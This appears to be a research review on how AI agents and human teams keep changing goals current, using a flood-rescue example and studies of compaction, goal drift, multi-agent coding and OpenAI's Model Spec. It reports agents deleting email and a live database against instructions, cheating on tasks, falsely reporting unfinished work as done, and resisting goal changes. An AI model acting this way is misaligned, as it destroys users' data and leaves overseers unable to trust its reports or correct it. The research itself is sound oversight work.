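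The researchers generated nearly 3,500 conversations in which language models played these people. Each had a hidden formula for scoring timetables, but had to talk as a parent or principal would. The assistant reached the best possible timetable in 65% of full conversations, compared with 17% after a single exchange, even when the simulated person tried to give all the relevant information at the start. This is a strong argument against expecting people to change a planner's priorities with a single message. But the simulated people had fixed preferences, and a real coordinator's may change during the conversation.

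Some of the assistants wrote their own code to change the planning model, which could introduce errors without warning. Another had just four tools, which let it require or forbid a starting time, change the weight on an objective, set a limit on an objective, or remove a constraint. These tools are close to Miller's requirements, prohibitions and policies, and none of them could produce an invalid model. Structured assistants like this one found better timetables in fewer exchanges than general-purpose chatbots, although the gap narrowed with newer language models.

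Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, ran a test much closer to the flood. Ten drone operators of varying experience directed three simulated drones that had to map a disaster area, find survivors and relay radio signals. A language model turned the operator's instructions into a structured order, with fields for the task, target, priority, constraints and area. It then wrote and briefly summarized a plan, and the drones did not move until the operator approved it. If the operator objected, for example by saying "Avoid the northwest quadrant" after a weather alert, the system treated the objection as a constraint and planned again.

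| How the operators directed the drones | Missions completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote the code by hand | 87% | 1,295 seconds |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 seconds |
| Full system, without human review | 62% | 387 seconds |
| Full system, with human review | 94% | 463 seconds |

Each row covers 100 attempts. The seven-point lead over handwritten code could easily be chance, and few rescuers would write code in an emergency anyway. The benefit of review is much clearer, since it took a little over a minute and raised the success rate by 32 points. Half of the failures without review happened when a drone flew into a dangerous wind that arose after take-off. Operators reported a much lower workload with the full system than when they wrote code, but Ji and colleagues give contradictory accounts of whether review itself raised or lowered it. The language model was fairly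 small and newer models have far surpassed it, so the 11% is a poor guide to what a current model could do without help.

Research on how well people supervise such systems has moved more slowly than the systems themselves. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (October 2026) turns a single instruction into a mission for several drones, but its developers have not yet done their planned study of operators' workload and ability to detect errors. The US Army has larger ambitions. In *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (2024), McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues proposed that staff could state objectives, correct plans by voice, forbid certain actions and give one goal more weight, with linked plans at several levels of command, but they reported no test.

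### When the machine infers the priorities

A planner might save people even more time if it could work out their priorities without being told. Schneider (2020) tried this with drone crews in a doctoral thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Operationalized Intent for Improving Coordination in Human-Agent Teams*. In his design, the operator still tells the machines what to do, and a program estimates *how* the operator wants it done. The estimate is a ranking of goals such as staying in the air longer, arriving on time and being able to manoeuvre.

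The design keeps constraints separate from this ranking. Some constraints must always hold, but an operator can override others when necessary. For example, a rule against descending below a safe altitude can't apply when the aircraft lands.

Schneider had seven experienced operators fly three simulated missions with many unexpected events, including a generator failure and the loss of a friendly aircraft. He paused each mission several times and asked them to rank nine goals. To compare two rankings, he added up how many places each goal had moved and divided by the largest possible total, which is 40 for nine goals. The result ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings that are as different as possible. Swapping the top and bottom goals gives 0.4, and two random rankings differ by 0.67 on average.

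Operators' rankings changed considerably during a mission, so there were changing priorities to estimate. But operators often disagreed in the same situation. At 12 of the 19 points where Schneider compared them, the typical difference between two operators was significantly greater than 0.4. Similar training did not give the operators the same priorities, as was also true of the company commanders who misjudged their commander's intent.

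The program learned from simulator data such as fuel level and distance from restricted airspace. On missions that Schneider had held back for testing, its median error was between 0.4 and 0.45, depending on the version. That is better than guessing, but as large an error as swapping the operator's first and last goals. The program had also already learned from other operators flying the same missions, which made the tests easier.

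The version that ranked best overall was also told who the operator was and which goal that operator currently put first, so it already had part of the answer. Its advantage over the other versions was small, and the versions did not differ significantly when Schneider compared the estimates closest to each pause. Still, asking a person for their top priority takes one short question, and the answer is more reliable than a guess.

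Schneider wanted steady estimates so that operators would not have to keep correcting them, and the ranking stayed the same from one estimate to the next more than 80% of the time. Steadiness is a problem when the situation changes suddenly. In one test mission, the generator failed and the operator's priorities shifted, but the program kept its old ranking even though its data showed the failure. An operator who had come to trust the display would have had little reason to check it then.

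The flood plans show how overconfidence makes this worse. Suppose the coordinator wants a weight of 0.3 on search, which makes plan B worth 5.1 and plan A 3.8. A program that wrongly infers 0.7 will choose plan A and lose 1.3. If the delay from asking the coordinator would lose 0.2, the program should ask unless its confidence in the inferred weight is at least 85%. A program with 90% confidence that is right nine times in ten loses only 0.13 on average by going ahead. If it is right only six times in ten, it still won't ask, and it loses 0.52 on average.

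In Schneider's design, one program estimates the operator's intent and sends that estimate to all the others, which keeps them consistent. If the estimate is wrong, the route planner, the camera controller and the rest will all act on the same mistake. Schneider therefore wanted operators to be able to see the estimate and set any goal's rank themselves. He did not test whether they would notice an error in time to correct it.

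## Do AI agents built on language models keep to a goal that changes?

A planning program stores its priorities as numbers that a person can read and replace. An AI agent usually has no such setting, and instead receives its goal in words that become part of the text it works from. People normally change the goal by adding more text and leaving the original wording in place.

### A goal made of text

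An agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it. At each step, the software sends the model a block of text, and the model replies with a message or an action. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), this text holds the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of its actions, such as the contents of a file it has read. The text normally begins with a system prompt, a standing instruction from whoever set up the agent. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and several models from early 2026 could take in about a million tokens.

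Suppose the flood rescuers replace the drone planner with an AI agent. The language model's input begins with "search the south bank first". By early afternoon, it also contains maps of the south bank, hundreds of reports from the drones there, and the agent's own messages about which southern street to search next. If the coordinator then types "main effort north", those three words are a tiny part of the input.

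An agent can fail to follow the change for three reasons. The change may never enter the context, for example because the coordinator announced it only by radio. The software may drop it when shortening a long context. Or it may stay in the context but influence the agent less than the older material does.

Researchers have tested all three, but the results go out of date quickly. The newest models in the experiments below include GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the experiments tested the strongest public models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how agents can lose a goal than of how often current agents do.

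### Changes that nobody tells the agent

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* notes that workers often pass on their goals in conversation, which leaves no record for an AI system to use. It also cites research showing that people give AI systems more detailed and prescriptive instructions than human colleagues get, because they expect the systems to have weaker judgement. Such instructions have the same weakness as an intent statement that only repeats the plan.

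A human drone operator might see the boats leaving and ask why. Language models have been less likely to check. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 study in which Shaikh and colleagues had models write the next turn in existing dialogues. The models made fewer of the moves that people use to establish that they understand each other, and appeared to assume common ground.

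Those models are now old, but Lindley and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 with similar findings. Models could still fail to ask clarifying questions, and they sometimes cleared up an ambiguous phrase but missed that the person had a different task in mind. People are partly responsible, since they give AI models little feedback and much of it is poor.

Shared files don't solve this on their own. A plan can stay in a folder long after the team has stopped following it, and an agent that opens the file may find nothing to show that the plan is stale.

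### What a summary leaves out

When a context is nearly full, the software usually has a model summarise the work so far. It then discards the original text and continues from the summary, a process called compaction. Anything the summary omits no longer reaches the model.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, wrote on X that OpenClaw, an open-source assistant she had let work on her inbox, began deleting her email even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". She had to run to her computer to stop it. She said compaction had removed the instruction.

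Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tried to reproduce the failure. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model from 2025, to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, they sent a message such as "continue", and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions.

The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains much of the problem but not all of it.

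They then inserted 15 constraints into long records of chats, tool use and research, and had several programs shorten the records. On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. Most of the programs used small or older models, but even GPT-5.4-mini kept between 7% and 98% of the constraints, depending on the material.

Results were much better with shorter records. In the tool-use records, the best result was about 90% at 10,000 tokens, and it fell as the records grew. In most settings, constraints near the end also survived more often than those at the beginning. A recent change of goal may therefore be more likely to survive the next summary than an instruction from the start of the day, but it will be less recent when the following summary is made.

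In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied stronger models on longer jobs. In one test, agents had to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. They were told not to copy the original, not to use the internet, and to write their own implementation. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73 of these three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and those by Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51, even though the request for a summary had asked for constraints that should persist.

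The losses built up because each summary drew on the one before. Across the models, the first summary was missing 0.92 rules on average, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65.

Compacting the context more often made little difference to the scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents could recover most of what they needed by rereading their own files, but the rules were only in the context. Someone who judged the agents by the finished program could not have told that the rules were gone. However, the agents that cheated had begun before the first compaction, so the missing rules did not explain when they started.

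Salle and colleagues also looked at 44 real coding sessions in which people had given 269 constraints. The next summary kept 81% of them, far more than in the tests with inserted constraints. One likely reason is that many of these constraints described the product itself, which the agent needs to know about to continue the work. The summaries lost 6% of the requirements for features, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

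The instructions in these tests did not change. Changing the goal adds the risk that a summary will keep the original instruction and drop the correction. The agent would then have a clear but wrong goal and no reason to ask about it.

### When earlier work outweighs the new goal

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it in a simulated investment fund. In one experiment, the agent's system prompt contained instructions to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but to pursue profit first. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice this, sell its shares in high-emission companies and buy shares in lower-emission ones.

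All four models drifted in at least some conditions, and they generally did worse the longer they spent pursuing profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 simulated quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right shares after 64 quarters, though it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. Both models are long out of date.

Agents were more likely to keep the wrong shares than to buy new ones. An agent in the flood might similarly send newly charged drones north but leave the others over the south bank. A coordinator who saw the first drones turn north could wrongly think the whole fleet was following the new priority.

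Arike and colleagues then tested whether the distance between the original instruction and the current step caused the drift. If it did, any text of the same length should have the same effect. They replaced the profit phase with one repeated token and found much less drift. Next, they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies and actions with random strings, and drift increased with the number of random replies. The agents seemed to continue the pattern of their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

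*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents' goal was profit, and they received messages urging them to care about emissions. They showed almost no drift over 30 steps, a large improvement on GPT-4o mini.

The newer models did worse when they took over from a weaker one. The researchers gave them the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal, and several continued in the same direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the fund experiments. In a simulated hospital queue, most models recovered from the weaker model's mistakes, so the effect depends on the task. Organisations that pass work from one agent to another still have reason for concern, because a new agent may treat its predecessor's errors as the way to do the job.

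In another test, the researchers rewrote the system prompt partway through, changing the goal from profit to lower emissions, without sending a message to announce the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the version of Sonnet that reasoned before answering usually switched. Someone who edits an agent's system prompt should therefore also tell the agent about the change.

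But an agent should not accept every change. When the system prompt set one goal and a user's message asked for the opposite, GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time, while the Gemini 2.5 Flash models usually followed the user. Either could be wrong in the flood. The agent should turn north if the coordinator tells it to, but not because a resident has emailed to complain. Menon and colleagues warn that agents which resist drift may also resist correction. An organisation needs agents that can tell who has the authority to change a goal, and resisting drift doesn't by itself give them that ability.

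Pressure to break instructions seems to work best when it appeals to something the model already favours. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, and the agents broke their instructions increasingly often when the pressure appealed to a value such as security or privacy.

### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete requests into pieces and revealed at most one per message. In one example, the user asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then says in later messages that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. A model that answers at this point will say three hours. The user then adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which makes the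 correct answer five hours.

Models often guessed early like this and then relied too much on their guess. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was about 65%, compared with 90% when the model received the whole request at once. The paper gives the average drop as 35% in one place and 39% in another. Newer models have since replaced those tested.

In that experiment, the user's goal became clearer but didn't change. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, changed the goal itself. Their simulated users added details, revised earlier ones and switched to related tasks, each twice per conversation. The last message always completed a question from an existing test, so the researchers could mark the answer in the usual way.

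| Task | GPT-5.5, whole request at once | GPT-5.5, after six changes | Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole request at once | Gemini 3.1 Pro, after six changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99% | 80.5% | 98% | 82% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Searching for answers | 65% | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Fixing software | 86% | 80% | 86% | 84% |

The drop in mathematics is the most striking, because both models could answer nearly all the questions when they received each one whole. The software results are less certain because they cover only 50 tasks, so Gemini's two-point drop represents a single task.

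Three other models, including GPT-5.1, scored zero on software after the changes. GPT-5.1 and several others used up their limit of 100 actions per message, mostly by looking through files instead of editing or testing them, so the zero scores do not mean that the models misunderstood every request.

Switching tasks hurt performance more than adding or correcting details. In mathematics, GPT-5.5 scored 87.5% after two switches, compared with 96% after two additions and 97% after two corrections. After a switch, the model has to work out which earlier details still apply. For example, when the coordinator moves the main effort north, the nightfall deadline still applies but the list of streets does not.

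Some of the loss may come from how questions are worded. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined models that look up documents before answering. Some did worse as soon as the researchers rewrote a question as a series of clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it as the conversation went on. At least one model lost almost no performance.

### Knowing the goal and acting on it

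An agent that works towards the wrong goal may have failed to detect that the goal changed, or it may have detected the change and failed to act on it. Tack and colleagues tested for these two failures separately. After each message in the mathematics conversations, they asked GPT-5.1 what the user currently wanted. Its answers were correct 98% of the time after two added details and 96% after two corrections, but only 82% after two switches.

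They also gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the current request with every message. On database queries, this raised its score after task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole request at once. So about 10 points of the 15-point loss came from failing to work out what the user wanted. The other five remained even when the model was told what the user wanted. These figures are rough because the test used only 100 queries.

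The investment experiments showed a clearer failure to act. Many of the newer models correctly identified the new goal and put each quarter's new money into the right shares, but did not sell the old ones. Part of the trouble was that the instruction was unclear. When Menon and colleagues specified that the budget included shares the fund already held, GPT-5-mini, which had struggled before, followed the goal consistently. "Main effort north" is unclear in the same way, because it leaves open whether drones already searching southern streets should finish them.

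*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses "constraint drift" for cases where a safety rule no longer controls what agents do, though it may still appear in the prompt, the summary or the final explanation. Asking an agent to repeat its goal, as an officer does in a confirmation brief, would not reveal this drift, so the coordinator also has to look at where the drones are going.

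It can be hard to tell afterwards which kind of failure occurred. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing, but it deleted the data in a live database. Lemkin published messages in which the agent admitted violating his instruction. The messages show that the agent could find the instruction when he asked, but not whether the instruction influenced it at all when it deleted the data. Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones, which protects live data whichever kind of failure occurs.

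### Agents that build software together

A team of agents can fail to follow a change of goal even if each agent could follow it alone. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, sorted such teams' failures into 14 kinds under three headings: poor specification, misalignment between agents, and weak checking of results. A change of goal could lead to failures under all three. The agents' roles might still be written for the old goal, one agent might not tell the others about the change, or a checking agent might judge the work by the old goal.

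An agent can also follow its role at the expense of the goal that role is supposed to serve. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a checking agent that rejects results the team could use because it puts too much weight on accepting only answers beyond doubt.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) directly tested cooperation between two agents on 652 programming tasks. In each task, the agents had to add different features to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked on its own copy and could see only its own assignment, though the two could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the copies and tested both features.

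Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The single agent had the advantage of seeing both assignments in one context and not needing to tell anyone about its changes, so the comparison measures the whole loss from dividing the work, including the loss of shared information. In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30% with four.

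Being able to send messages did not significantly improve the success rate, although some agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messaging. It did help most of them avoid editing the same lines. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the others. But agreeing on what to write is harder than dividing up the lines, and one pair that divided them successfully still failed because they never discussed which values their code should use.

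The researchers read through 50 failed attempts to find out what had gone wrong.

| Cause | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations of the partner | 42% | One agent announces where it will add code, and the other works as though that code won't exist |
| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promises to add a check and later reports it as done, but the merged program doesn't contain it |
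| Poor communication | 26% | One agent asks which approach the other prefers, gets no reply, and both carry on |

In the most common kind of failure, the agent received the information but did not use it, so confirming receipt would not have fixed the problem. The broken commitments are a problem for theories of joint commitment, which depend on members' reports. A false report that the work is done is worse than silence because it gives the partner a reason to stop checking.

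Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents should give their partners something to check, such as the exact code they have added. In the successful attempts, agents sometimes did similar things without being told to, such as agreeing on exact line ranges, confirming who would do what, or offering each other a choice between two complete plans. These tests used models from 2025, and newer ones may cooperate more reliably.

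### Obstacles missing from reports

People who set an organisation's goals depend on reports from those who carry them out. Suppose the coordinator asks the flood agent to search the north bank, but the map file for two streets is missing. The agent searches everything else and reports that the northern search is finished. Each statement in its report may be accurate, but the coordinator will release the boats while people are still waiting in those two streets. An obstacle like this is a significant change in resources, and the agent may be the only member of the organisation to have encountered it.

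The paired coding agents' false claims of finished work show that an agent's account of its own progress can be wrong, although those agents did not report to a supervisor. Lindley and colleagues also cite evidence that models do not consistently state their assumptions. If the flood agent assumed that the two unmapped streets were empty, it might not say so.

The coordinator could tell the agent to list every street it could not search and why, instead of asking only whether the search is finished. This might reveal that the map is missing, but compaction would have to preserve the instruction, and rules about how to work are among those that summaries most often omit.

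## How can organisations of people and AI agents keep their goals current?

An instruction that exists only in an agent's context can disappear when the software shortens that context. Many teams therefore keep their goals, plans and decisions in shared files that people and agents can open at any time. Somebody still has to keep the files up to date, and everyone has to know who may change them.

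### Three teams at Microsoft

Lindley and colleagues at Microsoft Research studied three teams that used AI agents on long projects during 2026. All three teams shared plenty of information but still stopped agreeing on what they were doing.

A small scientific team whose members usually worked in different places analysed large biological datasets. They kept slides, notes, data definitions and earlier work in a shared store called Common Context. Before settling on a plan, they had an agent ask them structured questions one at a time, and they often worked through the answers together. One question got three different answers from three people, which revealed a hidden disagreement.

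However, some of these discussions never reached the agent or the files. When one member passed an agent's analysis to a colleague with different expertise, the code showed what the analysis did but not necessarily why. Common Context didn't highlight changes, and members didn't always check it for updates. As a result, the people who took part in a discussion understood the work in a way that absent colleagues and the agents could not.

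A machine-learning research team set objectives every quarter, planned its work two weeks at a time and met every week. Between meetings, members could all believe they were pursuing the same objective while differing slightly about priorities, the next step or what would count as success. Because nobody was openly disagreeing, these differences often went unnoticed until the next meeting.

Agents made this harder to manage because they produced more code and analysis than any one team member could follow, and they had no way to check their work against a shared statement of the team's goals. A misunderstanding used to go only so far in two weeks, but an agent can build a great deal on a wrong assumption in that time.

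The third case was the researchers' own working environment, a shared store of files called the Assembly. It held the team's goals, detailed specifications, instructions for agents and a transcript of every meeting. Agents consulted the goals and specifications first. But the researchers often changed their thinking in meetings and in conversations with agents without updating the written goals. By the time of writing, the store held 186 transcripts but none of the conversations with agents. An agent could follow a goal file exactly and work towards something the team no longer wanted.

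Lindley and colleagues found no process in the Assembly for repairing outdated goals. This is striking because they study shared understanding and had built the store to preserve it. But they also knew what they were looking for, and their theory may have influenced how they interpreted their own experience. The other two cases are small, with four participants in the scientific team and seven in the machine-learning team, and the researchers used AI to help analyse the interviews. Together, the cases are good evidence that shared files can fail to keep a team in agreement, but they don't show how often this happens.

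### A record and its current standing

Lindley and colleagues distinguish a record from its standing when someone acts on it. In the flood, a file with the words "south bank first" is current at nine in the morning, but by three in the afternoon a newer decision has replaced it, even though the words in the file are the same.

People can also differ on the status of a record. The coordinator may regard a plan as settled while the boat commander still opposes it, or one team member may think a result has been checked enough when another does not. Writing "approved" at the top of a file and leaving it there is therefore risky. An edit history doesn't solve the problem, because a goal often goes out of date when the world changes and nobody edits the file.

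The researchers describe work as a cycle of building, acting, drifting and rebuilding. In the flood, the rescuers build a shared basis for action at the morning briefing, then act on it by searching the south bank. Each street they clear makes the morning's list less accurate. The leak in the north wall then makes their understandings of the situation differ much more. To rebuild, they need enough agreement to take the next step safely, and they can leave other differences unresolved.

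Rebuilding takes time, so Lindley and colleagues would reserve it for what they call consequential moments, when someone is about to act on a record whose standing is uncertain and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to others. Possible signs are that an action is difficult to reverse, that responsibility is being handed over, or that the team is about to commit to one interpretation. An evening shift change in the town hall would qualify, as would sending the boats home for the night.

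The researchers have not yet tested this framework on new projects. One weakness already appears in their own cases, where the machine-learning team did not know that its members' goals had diverged. People who feel certain won't stop to ask whether a goal is still current. A rule tied to a specific action, such as "check before sending any boat home", is easier to follow because it doesn't depend on anyone having doubts.

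### Giving goals their own layer

*Goals as a Representational Layer for Human-AI Collaboration* proposes storing goals as separate, structured entries instead of leaving them scattered through chats and documents. Each entry would link a goal to the requests, people, decisions and files that serve it, so both people and agents could look up why a task exists. This paper also comes from Microsoft, and Lev Tankelevitch worked on both papers, so the two are not independent.

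The proposed layer makes goals explicit, because people often don't state them or discover them only as they work. It also links goals at different levels, so that "search Mill Street" is connected to the larger goal "bring everyone out before the river peaks". These links can show conflicts, such as when a faster search of the north bank would use up the fuel for the night's supply run. The layer needs continuous updating, because people refine, reorder and abandon goals.

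An illustration in the proposal uses solid outlines for goals that a person has endorsed and dotted outlines for goals that are provisional or that a program has inferred. This distinction would be valuable in an emergency. If the coordinator asks about the school three times, an agent might reasonably infer that the school is a priority, but the coordinator may only be answering worried parents. The school should keep its dotted outline until the coordinator confirms that it is a priority.

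It may be best for programs to suggest goals and for people to decide which ones count. The proposal cites research in which people often left out objectives they later recognised as important, so a program's suggestions could help. The proposal also cites a 2026 study in which people were more likely to act on goals they had set themselves than on AI-generated ones, even when the AI's goals were equally relevant and better worded.

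The argument for such a layer is mostly theoretical. The Assembly partly tests the idea, since its agents also read written goals before anything else. Its main difficulty was the continuous updating that the proposal requires.

### What context files did for coding agents

Software developers already do something similar. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads before it starts work. The file usually describes the project and gives instructions about tools, tests and style.

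Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether these files help. They used 300 tasks from an existing benchmark of well-known Python projects whose developers had not written a context file, and built a new set of 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Four combinations of agent and model attempted the tasks, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2. Each worked without a context file and with an AI-written one, and on the new tasks also with the developers' own file. An attempt succeeded if the resulting code passed a set of tests.

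| Type of context file | Change in success rate | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, well-known projects | Down 0.5 points | Very easily (*p* = 0.87) |
| AI-written, less familiar projects | Down 2 points | Easily (*p* = 0.37) |
| Developer-written, less familiar projects | Up 2.4 points | Quite possibly (*p* = 0.21) |

The AI-written files raised the average cost of running the agents by 20% on the well-known projects and 23% on the others. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, the cost of a task on a well-known project rose from $1.30 to $1.51. The developers' files also raised costs, but agents succeeded significantly more often with them than with the AI-written files.

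The agents used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it did not, so they were not ignoring the files. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. But descriptions of how a project was organised did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) reached a similar result with 17 tasks and 288 runs. Context files made no measurable difference to whether the code was correct, although the experiment could not rule out an effect smaller than 10 to 15 percentage points. Most failures happened because the agents wrote the feature badly, which knowing more about the project would not have fixed.

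These findings are evidence against long files of general background, but much weaker evidence against records of goals. Gloaguen and colleagues gave the agents on their new tasks a detailed description of what to do, averaging about 210 words, and that goal never changed. An agent that already has a clear and current goal has little to gain from a second statement of it. The flood agent had trouble because its goal had changed. The code tests also could not give an agent credit for following a rule unrelated to correctness, such as leaving a certain file alone.

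*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) likewise argues that the result is a reason to stop assuming that context files help by default, but not to reject them all. A short rule that prevents a particular failure might still be worth the space it takes up. OpenAI's *Rethinking skills and prompts for GPT-6 Astra* advises developers to revisit their AGENTS.md files to avoid bloated context.

Stale files are also a concern because agents follow them. If a project stops using uv and nobody edits the file, agents will probably keep trying to use uv. A goal record should therefore be short enough for its owner to reread in full whenever something changes.

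### Who may change a goal

Suppose the coordinator types "north bank first" to the AI agent that plans the drones' searches. Ten minutes later, the boat commander types "south bank first" because he has seen people on a roof there. The agent needs some way to decide whose instruction applies.

AI companies publish rules for such conflicts. OpenAI's are in its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision that aims for models that can use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both.

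Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found that the revision left the order of authority fundamentally unchanged, so the detailed rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) are still a fair guide. A developer's instructions override a user's, and OpenAI's own rules override both, except for defaults that OpenAI lets developers or users change. When two instructions have equal authority, the later one replaces the earlier one. Quoted text and tool output have no authority unless a higher instruction gives them some.

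If the rescue service sets up the drone agent, the service is the developer, and the coordinator and the boat commander are both users. The table shows the result of applying the rules literally.

| What reaches the drone agent | How the rules treat it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator's "north bank first", after an earlier "south bank first" | The later instruction replaces the earlier one | A delayed copy of the old order could arrive last |
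| The boat commander's "south bank first", ten minutes later | Both people are users, so the commander's message replaces the coordinator's | The agent follows someone who has no authority over the main effort |
| A report from the fuel-planning agent that the coordinator now wants the south first | It has no authority if it arrives as the output of a tool | The report may be true, and the agent may disregard it |
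| A resident's email demanding a drone | It is quoted text and has no authority | The agent may overlook a useful address |

OpenAI's levels separate companies from their customers, but they don't describe who is in charge within a rescue service. The service has to add that in its developer instructions. It could name the coordinator as the only person who may change the order of the banks, but let the boat commander borrow two drones for up to 15 minutes. It could also tell the agent to check the goal record whenever another agent reports a change. The service's software would have to verify who sent each message, since anyone can type "this is the coordinator".

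Ranking people does not settle every conflict. Mirsky and colleagues point out that a disagreement about facts calls for investigation, competing proposals call for deliberation, and conflicting interests may need negotiation. If the boat commander reports that the north wall is dry and the coordinator says it is wet, the agent should send a drone to look rather than defer to the coordinator's higher rank. If both accept that the wall is leaking but want the drones on different banks, the coordinator should decide.

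The agent also shouldn't settle a conflict by quietly compromising. Mirsky and colleagues warn that combining several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities were favoured. In the flood, sending half the drones to each bank might look fair to both people but leave the boats with too few drones on either bank.

### Authority passed from one agent to another

Delegation makes authority harder to trace. Mirsky and colleagues observe that people usually state the result they want much more clearly than the decisions they are willing to give up. For example, someone may let an agent gather information but expect to make any important decision themselves. If that agent passes part of the work to a second agent, this unstated limit can easily be lost. Connecting the two agents does not establish who is responsible for each part of the work, or how the plan should change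 when one of them can't do its part.

The revised Model Spec covers part of this problem. According to Mowshowitz, it has a new note that a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. If the coordinator forbids the drone agent to fly over the hospital's helicopter pad, the drone agent should not ask a mapping agent to send an aircraft there instead.

An agent should never pass on more authority than it has. When it delegates a search, it should include the current goal, the limits that apply and the name of the person who can change them. It should also keep a list of the agents it has given work to, or a later change of goal may never reach them.

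Published rules only state how a company wants its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In the simulated investment fund, models from different companies resolved the same conflict in opposite ways. A rescue service should therefore give its agent conflicting instructions during an exercise and see what it does.

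### When an agent should stop and ask

An agent often has to fill in details that nobody gave it. "Main effort north" doesn't specify which street to start with, and an agent that asked about every street would be no help. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the chain of command also covers filling in such details, and that the model should carefully control the side effects of its actions when it does this.

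KIberblick describes an example from the revised Spec in which an agent pays invoices automatically but asks first if the supplier's bank details have changed. Permission to pay routine invoices doesn't clearly cover a payment to a new account, and the money may be hard to recover. Similarly, the drone agent in the flood may have general permission to drop life rafts, but it should ask before dropping its last one if the person in the water has moved towards the boats.

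The revised rules also limit what an agent may infer from past interactions. According to KIberblick, a request made in one situation should not become a lasting preference unless the user says so, and a preference the model inferred should never override an explicit instruction of the same or higher authority. If the coordinator wanted a drone above the school in the morning, the agent should not keep one there after an order to send every drone north.

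The agent may suspect that the order is a mistake. Mowshowitz reports that the model should check with people who might not endorse their own request on reflection, but should not treat its prediction of their decision as one they have already made. The drone agent can therefore warn the coordinator that twelve people are still on southern roofs, but it should not keep the drones there in the expectation that the coordinator will change the order.

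OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling side effects from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regretted the change. A rescue service that doesn't want a tired boat commander to switch off an important safeguard should put that safeguard in the developer's instructions.

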